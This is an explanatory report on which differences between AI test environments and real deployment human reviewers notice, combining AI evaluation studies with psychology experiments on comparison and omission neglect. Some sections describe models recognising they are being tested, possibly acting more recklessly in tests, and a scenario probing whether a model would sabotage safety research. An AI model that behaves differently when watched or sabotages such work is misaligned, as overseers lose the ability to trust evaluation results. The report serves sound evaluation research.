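# Which gaps between test environments and real deployment human evaluators notice

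## What counts as a gap between a test and real use, and who has to notice it?

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system tasks, record what it does and score the result. Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge how much harm a model could do. Both want to know how the system will behave with real users, but test conditions always differ somewhat from those of real use. A coding assistant that does well on a practice project may do better or worse on a real one. People have to notice such differences before they can allow for them, and this task falls largely to human reviewers, meaning the people who design evaluations, read the records of them or judge them from outside.

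### Basic terms

Evaluation is usually defined broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, includes any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impact, before or after release. Deployment is the use of an AI system by real users with real consequences. The report defines the deployment environment to include the institution around the system as well as the technology, so it covers a company's code review habits as well as its servers.

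A transcript is the written record of one session with the system. For an agent, a system that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, the transcript includes every tool use. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains the reservation. A reviewer who sees only the transcript may never learn whether the reservation exists.

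A gap is any difference between the conditions of a test and those of deployment, whether or not the results also differ. For example, a test that runs on a Tuesday differs from deployment on a Wednesday, even though the difference doesn't matter. Bengio and colleagues use a similar phrase, "evaluation gap", but for a mismatch in results, where performance before release fails to predict behaviour in the world.

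External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the idea from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a causal relationship survives a change of persons, settings, treatments or outcomes. For example, engineers test a self-driving car for certain roads, weather and traffic, and any claim about other roads needs further evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) generalises from this that the conditions are part of the claim. On that view, "the assistant solves 90% of tasks" is incomplete unless it specifies whose tasks, and where.

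What a user types next to a chatbot or agent depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the surrounding workflow, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, so past conversations alone cannot show what future ones will contain. Reviewers therefore have no complete description of deployment to compare the test with, and rely on what they know or can imagine of it.

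### Six kinds of gap

Suppose a firm wants to adopt a coding assistant. Its testers use the developer interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. They build a simulated code repository, which holds a project's files and their history, and write a script to stand in for the user. The assistant does well, and the firm gives it to 500 engineers, who open it in the vendor's consumer app and use it on the firm's own code. Here are six of the gaps between this test and real use.

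| Kind of gap | In the test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short bug fixes with known answers | Bug fixes, but also redesigns that nobody has fully specified |
| Environment | A tidy repository of 60 files | Fifteen years of code, much of it without documentation |
| User | A script that writes like one experienced engineer | 500 people, some of them new to the firm or to AI |
| Access mode | The API, with instructions from the testers | The app, with the vendor's own instructions and memory |
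| Consequences | No counterpart | A live service that a bad edit can take down |
| Scale or time | No counterpart | Colleagues' assistants changing the same files at the same moment |

The live service and the colleagues' assistants are omissions, features of deployment that the test lacks. In the other four rows, the test has a counterpart of a different kind. This is roughly the distinction psychologists draw between nonalignable and alignable differences.

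Task gaps are differences in the work itself. Anthropic's guide mentions Qodo, a code-review startup that was at first unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests allowed the model one attempt at each problem, so they missed its gains on longer, more complex work. The company then built a new set of tests.

An environment gap is a difference in what surrounds the user's request: the files, the tools, the simulated people, and the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) matched three such features of simulated coding sessions to a real product: the system prompt, the tool definitions, and the reminders the product inserts during a session.

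User gaps are differences between the users in a test and the users in deployment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* highlights two contrasts, between novices and expert practitioners and between people with and without experience of AI. User gaps partly overlap with environment gaps, since a badly simulated user is also a flaw in the test environment. But even a perfectly convincing simulation of one senior engineer would leave out the other 499 users.

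Access mode is the route by which someone reaches the model, either the API or the consumer app, which most of the public uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, list what the app often adds: further system instructions, safety mechanisms, memory of earlier conversations, and routing, which decides how the service handles each request. These additions can change the answer to the same prompt, and the difference is easy to miss because the model has the same name in both places. Klem and Peters also cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users, in which 96% of the studies had worked mainly through the API.

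Tests and real use differ in their consequences because a test has to be safe to run. An assistant that deletes a simulated database harms nobody. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a model that works this out will act more recklessly than it would in real use.

Gaps in scale or time can make a system look weaker than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the agent used, up to 50 million. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A test that stops the agent early will understate what it can do for a user who lets it run longer.

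### Task gaps and environment gaps

The division between task and environment comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Their sabotage scenarios illustrate a task gap because the work is high-stakes and sensitive, and models probably do not yet do much of it in deployment.

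One example of an environment gap comes from Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one AI model simulates both the user and the computer for the model under test. When the simulating model had little guidance, it invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned output that looked fake, and played the user implausibly. Human reviewers noticed these flaws informally, and there is no count of how often they spotted or missed them.

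The researchers separated the two kinds by holding one of them still. They collected real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise each session as a task. They then ran those tasks through the simulation. A real session and its simulated twin share a task, so whatever sets them apart belongs mostly to the environment. A sabotage scenario in the same simulation shares the environment and changes the task. (The comparisons came from model judges, AI models that rate or compare transcripts, which found the sabotage scenarios much easier to pick out.)

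The two kinds of gap need different remedies. Engineers can often close an environment gap by copying the product. Souly and colleagues did this by intercepting the requests that Claude Code sends and rebuilding its tools to match. A task gap may have no such remedy, because a test for rare and dangerous behaviour has to offer an opportunity for it. Souly and colleagues argue that the test still represents deployment fairly if the same tasks occur as often there, because any oddness a model detects in the tasks will also be present in deployment. The argument holds if that condition is met, but nobody has the figures to check it for work that models do not yet do.

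### Four steps that can each fail

Noticing a gap involves several steps. Someone has to detect that the test and real use differ, name the difference, judge whether it matters, and then record it or act on it.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. One of the firm's reviewers might read a transcript from the simulated repository and feel that it is too smooth but be unable to say why. A colleague might notice that the scripted user never changes its mind but wrongly decide that this is harmless. Another might see that it matters and mention it over lunch but leave it out of the report. The firm's managers see the same clean score in all three cases.

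The test's designer is in the best position to name gaps, having chosen the repository, the script and the access mode. The designer can do this without reading transcripts, but needs to know about the deployment. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, recommends that a test reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". The designer therefore also has to judge which departures from those conditions are tolerable.

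Readers of transcripts have only the text to work from, and their main job is to detect and name gaps. Anthropic's guide says this kind of reading catches subtle problems that automated checks miss. It also says that the work is slow, coverage is inconsistent, and tired readers make less reliable judgments. NAAIMES directs readers particularly towards failed runs and anomalous outputs, which is sensible for finding bugs but less obviously so for finding gaps. If the assistant succeeds because the practice repository was too tidy, the run is neither failed nor anomalous, and a reader who follows that priority may never read its transcript.

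An outside reviewer, such as a government institute or an auditor, did not build the test and often knows less about it. Much of this reviewer's job is to judge the results and act on them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case, from a document that Anthropic published, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its makers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The clue came from the model, so the case does not show that the evaluator could have identified the features that gave the test away.

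*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes an item for recording which contexts, populations and deployment settings the test represents poorly, and how far that limits the conclusions. An item like this should preserve observations that evaluators would otherwise mention only in conversation. It helps less with gaps that nobody has identified, although a direct question may prompt someone to look for them.

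### When the model notices first

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. This makes gaps more serious when reviewers miss them, because the model may still respond to them. Its good behaviour may then depend on a feature of the test that deployment lacks, and the reviewers will have no reason to doubt the score.

Li and colleagues treat this awareness as a capability, separate from any tendency to act on it. They showed twelve AI models a mixture of test and deployment transcripts and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, where guessing gives 50%. These results come from models answering a direct question, so they don't measure how often a model raises the question for itself or how human readers would score on the same transcripts.

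It is less clear whether models act on what they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed explicit remarks about being tested in the reasoning of several openly available models, and the answers changed little, if at all. Both findings can be true because the experiments altered different things, and a model's remarks about a test may affect its behaviour less than recognition it doesn't state. Reviewers have enough reason to plan for this risk, but its size is unknown.

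### What kinds of evidence exist

Few experiments have studied human reviewers directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and sorted them into eight streams, including benchmark validity, the reliability of model judges, and governance. None of the streams is about what human reviewers notice. A heavily studied topic would probably have its own stream, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because a study of reviewers could be included in another stream.

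Much of the evidence on people reviewing AI is therefore indirect. It comes from audits of published evaluations, accounts of failures after release, and remarks that evaluators make in passing about their own tests, like those of Souly and colleagues on Petri. Audits and failures show which gaps got through, but seldom at which of the four steps. Experiments with model judges are more plentiful and easier to control, but a model may use cues that no person would notice, and NAAIMES advises checking model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Psychologists have run careful experiments on how people compare things and what they overlook. These have the advantage of studying people directly, but the participants mostly compared words, pictures or everyday objects, which are much easier to hold in mind than a transcript of a long coding session.

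## Why are differences easier to name between things that are alike?

People find it easier to say how a hotel differs from a motel than how it differs from a tape deck, even though a hotel and a tape deck differ in far more ways. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, and their explanation suggests which gaps a reviewer will find easy to name. Applying it to reviewers is an inference, because the participants were mostly students and nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with people who review AI evaluations.

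### Pairing up the parts

The explanation is a theory called structural alignment. According to it, a person comparing two things has a mental description of each, including its parts and how they relate. The person looks for the best way to pair the parts of one description with the parts of the other, then finds differences by comparing the paired parts.

Gentner and Markman (1994), in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, illustrate this with two drawings. The left one has a striped circle above a checked square, and also a triangle. The right one has a striped square above a checked circle. A viewer could pair the shapes by kind, circle with circle and square with square, or by position, top with top and bottom with bottom.

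Two rules limit which parts a viewer can pair. Under one-to-one mapping, each part can pair with at most one part of the other drawing. The left-hand circle can pair with the other circle, which has the same shape, or with the striped square, which has the same position, but not with both. Under parallel connectivity, a viewer who matches two relations must also match the things they relate, in the same order. We can write the left-hand drawing as above(circle, square) and the right-hand one as above(square, circle), so matching the two "aboves" requires pairing each circle with the other drawing's square. A viewer who pairs the two circles can't also match the "aboves".

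When several pairings obey both rules, people tend to prefer the one that preserves the largest connected system of relations. Here that means pairing by position. The top shape is then a circle in the left drawing and a square in the right one. This is an alignable difference, because both drawings have a top shape. The triangle has no partner, so it is a nonalignable difference. The differences depend on the pairing, so a viewer who paired the shapes by kind would instead report that the circle had moved from top to bottom.

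Structural alignment predicts that differences, at least alignable ones, are harder to find between things with little shared structure, because those things have few corresponding parts to compare. An older and simpler view predicts the opposite. It treats each thing as a collection of separate features and counts any feature the two don't share as a difference, so things with less in common have more differences, and it should be easier to find one.

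### Naming one difference against the clock

Gentner and Markman tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student received a sheet of 40 word pairs, 20 similar and 20 dissimilar, and had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as possible. The experimenters warned that there wasn't enough time for all 40 and told the students to do the easiest pairs first. Both kinds of pair used the same 80 words, so word choice could not favour either kind. For example, half of the students saw "hotel" with "motel", and the other half saw it with "tape deck". A separate group of 40 students rated the pairs on a nine-point similarity scale, giving the similar pairs an average of 7.00 and the dissimilar pairs 1.67.

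Two people then sorted the answers. A difference counted as alignable if the student gave contrasting properties for both things (a hotel is expensive, a motel is cheap) or made an explicit comparison (a hotel is more expensive). Almost everything else counted as nonalignable, including the answer that people read magazines but not kittens.

On average, students named a difference for 11.44 similar pairs and 5.88 dissimilar ones. They named alignable differences for 8.97 similar pairs and 3.88 dissimilar ones, which accounts for about nine tenths of that gap. They named nonalignable differences for 2.47 similar pairs and 2.00 dissimilar ones, and chance could explain this difference.

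Students also gave more varied answers for similar pairs. With dissimilar pairs, 42% of the answers concerned what the things are for and 23% what category they belong to. With similar pairs, students also mentioned size, location, power source, age and temperature. This variety suggests that they weren't relying on one easy formula for similar pairs, such as always comparing sizes.

The students had chosen which pairs to answer, though, and similar pairs may have caught their attention. In experiment 2, Gentner and Markman removed that choice by giving 24 students a sheet of 40 similar pairs and another 24 a sheet of 40 dissimilar pairs, again with five minutes. On average, the students named differences for 18.42 similar pairs and 13.79 dissimilar ones, and most of the gap again came from alignable differences (15.63 against 11.54).

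The advantage of similar pairs shrank from nearly double in experiment 1 to about a third in experiment 2. The instruction to start with the easiest pairs probably enlarged the gap in experiment 1 by encouraging students to spend most of their five minutes on similar ones. Experiment 2 therefore gives the better estimate of how much similarity helps.

Another possibility is that people have compared hotels with motels before and just remember the answer. Gentner and Gunn (1998), in *Structural Alignment Facilitates Discovering Differences*, addressed this by giving 48 students a first task with the same word pairs. Half of the students named something the two things had in common, such as that a tree and a child both grow. The other half named a connection between them, such as that a child climbs a tree. Everyone then named differences against the clock, for the old pairs and some new ones.

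Students who had looked for common features named differences for 8.5 old pairs and 7.1 new ones. Students who had looked for connections did no better on the old pairs, naming differences for 6.1 of them and 7.2 new ones. So it helped to have compared the two things rather than just thinking about them together. Remembered answers may still have contributed to the 1994 result, but alignment seems to help even without them.

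The basic effect is plausible and appears in several designs, but one research group produced most of the evidence. Gentner took part in most of the follow-up work, and independent replications of the 1994 experiments are hard to find. A later paper on children's learning, *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle*, still relies on Gentner and Gunn for evidence that comparison itself brings out alignable differences.

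### Listing every difference

A reviewer usually tries to list all the important gaps, which is a different task from naming one difference for each of many pairs. In *Splitting the Differences*, Markman and Gentner (1993) studied a task closer to the reviewer's. They asked 32 students to say aloud as many differences, or as many common features, as they could in up to a minute per word pair. One student said that a police car is a car while an ambulance is usually a van, which is an alignable difference. The student also said that a police car usually has weapons in it and an ambulance doesn't, which the researchers counted as nonalignable.

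The lists of differences for similar and dissimilar pairs were about equally long. The table shows this result alongside those from 1994. The first two rows give the number of pairs for which students named a difference, but the last row gives the number of differences per pair.

| Experiment | Time allowed | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner and Markman, experiment 1 | Five minutes for 40 mixed pairs | 11.44 | 5.88 |
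| Gentner and Markman, experiment 2 | Five minutes for 40 pairs of one kind | 18.42 | 13.79 |
| Markman and Gentner, experiment 1 | Up to one minute for each pair | 4.91 | 5.23 |

Students listed more alignable differences for similar pairs (4.14 against 3.32) and more nonalignable ones for dissimilar pairs (2.07 against 0.62). A second experiment used pairs at four levels of relatedness, from two vehicles to a vehicle and an abstract idea. The average number of differences listed stayed between 3.35 and 3.43 at every level, but the share of nonalignable ones rose as the things became less related. One plausible reason is that people start with the parts they can pair, then turn to features that only one of the things has if they run out of pairs and still have time.

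With pictures, however, people listed more differences for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, in a 1996 experiment by Markman and Gentner described in *Analogy as a mechanism of comparison* (Lovett, Sagi and Gentner, 2007). Similarity therefore lengthens the list of differences in some conditions and leaves it unchanged in others. If the length of a list reflected how much two things really differ, people would have listed many more differences for the dissimilar pairs, but they did not do so in any of these experiments.

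Markman and Gentner also found, without having predicted it, that students listed fewer alignable differences for pairs of abstract words (an average of 1.75) than for pairs of concrete ones (3.23). If reviewers are similar, they should find it easier to describe gaps in files and tools than gaps in something like responsibility or trust.

Alignable differences also seem easier to remember. In a 1997 experiment by Markman and Gentner, people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures. Half an hour later, they saw an object from one picture and wrote down what else they could remember of that picture. They recalled an average of 2.35 pieces of information when the object had been an alignable difference and 1.32 when it had been a nonalignable one. A reviewer who writes a report several days after reading the transcripts might forget some gaps, and would be most likely to forget the nonalignable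 ones.

### Detecting a difference and naming it

Similarity makes it easier for people to name a difference between two things, but harder to detect that they differ. *What Difference Reveals About Similarity* (Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, 2012) showed this in four experiments with images. People were faster to detect that two images differed when the images were very dissimilar, but faster to state a difference when the images were similar.

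An earlier experiment from the same group shows the size of the two effects. Lovett, Sagi and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Perceptual Similarity as Analogy Resolves the Paradox of Difference Detection*, used pairs of images, each showing five silhouettes in a frame. The images in a pair had either the same arrangement or different ones, and shared either four of their five objects or one. Twenty students judged whether the images were the same or different, and 33 others typed a difference between them.

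Viewers took 1.67 seconds to say "different" when both the arrangement and the objects were similar, and 1.11 seconds when neither was. They took about 4.0 seconds to name a difference when the arrangement was the same and 4.2 seconds when it was different, a small but statistically reliable effect. Sharing most of the same objects made no reliable difference to naming time. The theory predicts that a shared arrangement will help, because the arrangement determines which parts a viewer can pair.

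The arrangement seems to have affected the answers as well as the speed. For one pair of images with the same arrangement, 12 of 17 students named an alignable difference, typically that one image had a star where the other had a plus sign. For a pair with different arrangements, only 4 of 14 named an alignable difference, and none of them mentioned the star and the plus sign.

Lovett and colleagues explain the results with a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which aligns two descriptions in stages. It first finds every possible match between their individual elements, including matches that conflict. It then groups these into clusters that obey the one-to-one and parallel-connectivity rules, and finally merges compatible clusters into one overall pairing. A viewer can say "different" right after the first stage if it produces too few matches for the two images to be identical.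 To name a difference, the viewer normally has to finish the pairing, which is quicker when the images share more structure.

Very conspicuous differences are an exception. If one picture contains an elephant and the other doesn't, people can say so without pairing anything.

Students in the 2009 experiment also missed some differences, answering "same" to about 17% of the image pairs that were different. According to Lovett, Sagi and Gentner, such errors are more common when the images are similar.

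This may be what happens when a reviewer feels that a transcript is too smooth but can't say why. The reviewer may have noticed that too little matches a real session without yet working out which parts of the two correspond. When a test copies deployment very closely, the reviewer may instead judge that it looks real and stop checking, although a careful comparison would reveal differences that are easy to describe. No experiment has tested either suggestion on people who read AI transcripts.

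### Which differences weigh more?

The theory also predicts that alignable differences make two things seem less alike overall than nonalignable differences do. Zachary Estes and Uri Hasson, psychologists at Princeton University, found the opposite.

Estes and Hasson (2001), in *Structural Alignment in Similarity and Difference of Simple Visual Stimuli*, showed people a simple figure and two altered versions of it, and asked which version was more similar to the original. One version had an extra black triangle, a nonalignable difference. The other had one of three alignable differences: a recoloured shape, a new arrangement, or a replaced shape. People chose the recoloured figure over the one with the triangle 74% of the time, and the rearranged figure 69% of the time. They chose the figure with a replaced shape about as often as the one with the triangle (53%). None of the alignable differences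 made a figure seem less similar to the original than the extra triangle did.

Estes and Hasson reached the same conclusion in their full article, *The importance of being nonalignable* (2004), and added that the weight of a difference also depends on its context. They accepted that alignable and nonalignable differences are distinct, and disputed only which kind has more influence.

Gentner's group replied that people may have been counting. Every figure has some number of shapes, so two shapes against three is an alignable difference. Estes and Hasson had raised this possibility themselves in 2001. In *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons* (2005), Jameson, Gentner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 students and asked them to explain each choice. The students chose the version with the original number of shapes 76% of the time, which confirmed the finding.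 Students who mentioned number were more likely to choose that version, while those who mentioned the extra shape tended to choose the version that contained it, perhaps because they gave the extra shape little weight.

Jameson and colleagues then gave 56 other students richer figures, with nine shapes in a three-by-three grid. One version replaced a shape inside the grid, and the other added a shape outside it. This time the students judged the version with the extra shape to be more similar 81% of the time, and only one student mentioned number.

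The reply is partly convincing. The second experiment shows that the original result does not extend to all pictures, and Jameson and colleagues argue that most real comparisons involve rich structure of this kind. But the reasons people give after a choice may not have caused it. The richer figures also changed two things at once. They had more internal structure, and the step from nine shapes to ten is less noticeable than the step from two to three. Jameson and colleagues acknowledged this and were running further studies to separate the two effects.

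If an extra triangle becomes an alignable difference whenever someone counts the shapes, then we can't predict which differences will be alignable until we know how people describe what they see. For example, a reviewer who thinks of "the number of people who approve an edit" will treat zero versus one as an ordinary alignable difference, but without that category in mind, the reviewer will have to notice that a person is absent.

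How much a difference affects overall similarity is a separate question from how easily people can state it, so neither set of results undermines the experiments on naming. The results do suggest that an omission can stand out when the comparison is simple. If a diagram of the test has two boxes and a diagram of deployment has three, a reviewer will probably see the extra box. The same omission would be much harder to notice in a transcript of several hundred steps.

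### From word pairs to test environments

In the earlier example, a firm that wants to give a coding assistant to 500 engineers tests it with a script in place of the user. Suppose the script also approves each finished edit, whereas in deployment an engineer asks for the edit and a colleague approves it. If a reviewer matches the two requests, parallel connectivity requires pairing the script with the engineer. One-to-one mapping allows the script only one partner, so the colleague has no counterpart.

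The script and the real users have the same role, so the reviewer should find it easy to say that the script writes like one experienced engineer while the real users vary. The absent colleague is a nonalignable difference, meaning one with no counterpart in the other setting, so the comparison doesn't draw attention to it.

Suppose the firm also has a cruder test, a multiple-choice quiz about programming. A reviewer who compares the quiz with deployment will quickly see that they differ, and may write that the quiz involves answering questions while the real job is to change code. For dissimilar word pairs, students also mostly named differences in function or category. The simulated repository has many more parts that correspond to something in deployment, so the reviewer can mention its 60 files, unusually good documentation, single user and use of the API.

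The simulated repository may therefore produce a longer list of gaps than the quiz, even though it is much closer to real use. This is an inference from experiments on words and pictures, and it is best supported for reviewers who work quickly. With more time, the two lists might be equally long, as they were for Markman and Gentner's students in 1993. Either way, counting the gaps would help a manager little in judging which test is better, and could even lead them to choose the quiz.

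The list of gaps probably grows as a crude test becomes more realistic, then shrinks as the test approaches a perfect copy of deployment, which would have no gaps to list. A test that replays real sessions with the product's own tools may have few. A list of four gaps could therefore come from a poor test or an excellent one. The wording of the entries may be more informative than their number. "It is only a quiz" suggests that the reviewer found little in the test to compare with deployment, while "the app inserts a reminder that the test lacks" suggests that the reviewer could compare the two in detail.

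In the 2009 experiment, students also named differences faster when two images had the same arrangement, whether or not they contained the same objects. If this carries over to simulations, reviewers should find it easier to compare deployment with a simulation that follows the firm's real workflow but uses invented files than with one that uses the firm's real files in an unfamiliar workflow. Matched pairs of real and simulated sessions should then also be good material for review.

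To align a test with deployment, a reviewer needs a description of each, and often has only one. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the configuration in which they collected their evidence and state which claims about deployment that evidence supports. Such a report would describe the test well, but the reviewer would still need a description of deployment and might have to imagine it.

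Gentner and Markman describe an experiment in which Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw people who do not exist. The children mostly drew ordinary people with altered parts, such as two heads or three legs. A reviewer who has never watched the firm's engineers at work may likewise imagine deployment as an altered version of the test, with more files and less patient users. The colleague who approves the edits would then be missing from the reviewer's descriptions of both the test and deployment, so even a careful comparison would not reveal the gap.

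## Why do reviewers overlook what a test leaves out?

A reviewer reading a transcript from the firm's simulated repository might come across a file dated 2031, or a scripted user who thanks the assistant in exactly the same words every time. A careful reader has a chance of catching these oddities because they are in the text. Careful reading won't do much to help the reviewer notice that the test leaves out the colleague who approves edits in deployment, because nothing in the transcript prompts the reviewer to think of that colleague.

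Experiments in psychology, consumer research and medicine help explain why it is hard to notice what a test leaves out, although their participants judged cars, cards, products and patients rather than AI evaluations. The results point to two separate problems. People may fail to think of what is missing, or they may know about it and still judge as if it made no difference.

### Causes missing from a list

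A fault tree is a branching list of the possible causes of a failure. Engineers use them to estimate how likely a complex system, such as a nuclear plant, is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a tree lacks some of its main branches, using the familiar example of a car that won't start.

The full tree named six causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a category for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Two other groups of students saw pruned trees, which named only three of the six causes but kept "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

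Cars still fail for reasons that a fault tree omits, so the share of any omitted cause should move to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three causes should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed 14.0%, according to the researchers' later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

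| Participants | Causes left in the pruned tree | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved about a sixth of the missing share to "other" with one pruned tree and a little over a quarter with the second. They assigned the rest to the causes they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

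The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics correctly moved about 41% of the missing share and the students only 16%. The mechanics still left more than half of that share in the wrong place, and the size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

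In a second study, seeing a pruned tree, with its shorter list of causes, also led people to judge that a car was less likely to fail to start.

Suppose the firm's review form has headings for the task, the files, the user and the access mode, then a box for other gaps. The live service and the colleagues' assistants that change the same files would both go in the box. If reviewers behave like the students, they will give the box too little weight, and the short form may make trouble after release seem less likely. The box alone wouldn't solve this, because the students also had one, along with an explicit warning.

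Professional risk analysts have made similar mistakes. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Someone who assessed each system separately could easily have overlooked the cables. Similarly, a test that runs one assistant at a time leaves out the files that assistants share.

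### Why the missing causes lose weight

Fischhoff and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples of it come to mind easily. A tree that includes batteries makes people think of flat batteries but doesn't remind them of a faulty ignition. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer R. W. Kates, who found that people had trouble imagining floods that had never happened, and that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers worried about.

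Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means the categories have vague boundaries. A student who thinks of a corroded starter cable might put it under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system. Credibility means people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, so they assign little probability to any others. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and separately observed people generating causes to isolate availability.

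In all of these explanations, people assign too little to "other", but the explanations differ on whether the missing causes came to mind. Ambiguity is the most serious challenge to availability, because it implies that people thought of the cause but put it under another heading. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because moving a cause to another heading shouldn't change the total, yet people with pruned trees judged starting failures to be less likely overall.

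Credibility fits that finding better, and it may affect reviewers more than it affected students. When a respected institute publishes a list of gaps to check, a reviewer has some reason to believe it covers the important ones. That trust becomes a problem if the institute wrote its list for chatbots and the reviewer is using it for a coding agent.

### Absence as a clue

People also learn much more easily from something present than from something absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Newman, Wolff and Hearst established it in humans in 1980, using cards with four symbols each. Participants guessed whether each card was "good", found out whether they were right, and tried to work out the rule as soon as they could. For some participants, a card was good if it had a triangle, and for others, it was good if it had none. People discovered the first rule far more easily,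 even though the two rules are equally simple and the triangle is equally informative under both.

A rule can be much harder to learn when it depends on an absent feature than on a present one. *Concepts*, a teaching page from Tufts University, describes a classroom demonstration in which students choose between pairs of numbers and learn at once whether they chose correctly. Most students work out the rule within ten trials when it depends on a feature that is present, but hardly anyone works it out within 20 when the feature is absent. The page doesn't report data, but published experiments have found the same asymmetry in several species.

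Visual search shows a similar pattern. People find a circle with a line through it just as fast no matter how many plain circles surround it. Finding a plain circle among circles with lines takes longer with each circle added, which suggests that people check them one at a time.

Reviewers both learn rules and weigh evidence. *Missing the Dog That Failed to Bark* (2013) examines whether people choosing between two hypotheses also give more weight to clues that are present than to clues that are absent. A reviewer, for example, might be deciding whether a session is real or simulated. The absence of a second person in the conversation could be just as informative as an error message that looks fake.

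The reviewer is worse off in one respect than the people with the cards. Those who had to learn the "no triangle" rule still saw triangles on some cards and received feedback after every guess. In the firm's test, no session includes a colleague approving the edits, so a reviewer who reads only test transcripts never sees this step, and nobody tells the reviewer that a session without it is unrealistic. Reading some real sessions would at least give the reviewer examples with approval to compare against the test.

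### Judging from half the information

Consumer researchers have studied a closely related tendency they call omission neglect, which is insensitivity to missing or unknown information. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues developed the idea starting in the early 1990s, mostly by asking people to evaluate products from incomplete descriptions. Participants might read praise for a camera's lens but nothing about its battery. People often form extreme opinions from such descriptions and hold them confidently, when it would be more sensible to form moderate opinions and hold them with some doubt.

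Reviewers overlook what a test leaves out partly because they overestimate the importance of what its description includes and underestimate the importance of what it omits. They may also guess at missing information from what they can see, for instance by assuming that a beautiful product works well. Similarly, an assistant that fixes bugs neatly in a practice repository may seem likely to be careful around a live service, although the test provides no evidence of that.

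A larger experiment, whose summary appears in beSpacific's *The illusion of information adequacy*, suggests that people seldom notice what they haven't been told. Of its 1,261 participants, some read all the information about a hypothetical decision and others read about half. Those with half assumed their information was about as adequate and considered themselves just as competent to decide. Their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read, but they expected most other people to agree with them. Two reviewers who see different halves of the evidence about the coding assistant could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each expecting the other to agree.

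Knowledge reduces omission neglect in some conditions. Consumers become more sensitive to missing information when they learn which attributes matter before evaluating a product. Someone who knows that battery life matters in a camera can notice that the description doesn't mention it. An engineer who has been woken at night by a crashed service is more likely to ask what the assistant could break. A specialist in AI evaluation without that experience may not ask, even if they know much more about models.

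Knowledge of deployment helps a reviewer only if they recall it during the review. The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, and those who saw the full tree attributed about a quarter of failures to the ignition. When the ignition branch was missing, many mechanics seem not to have used what they knew.

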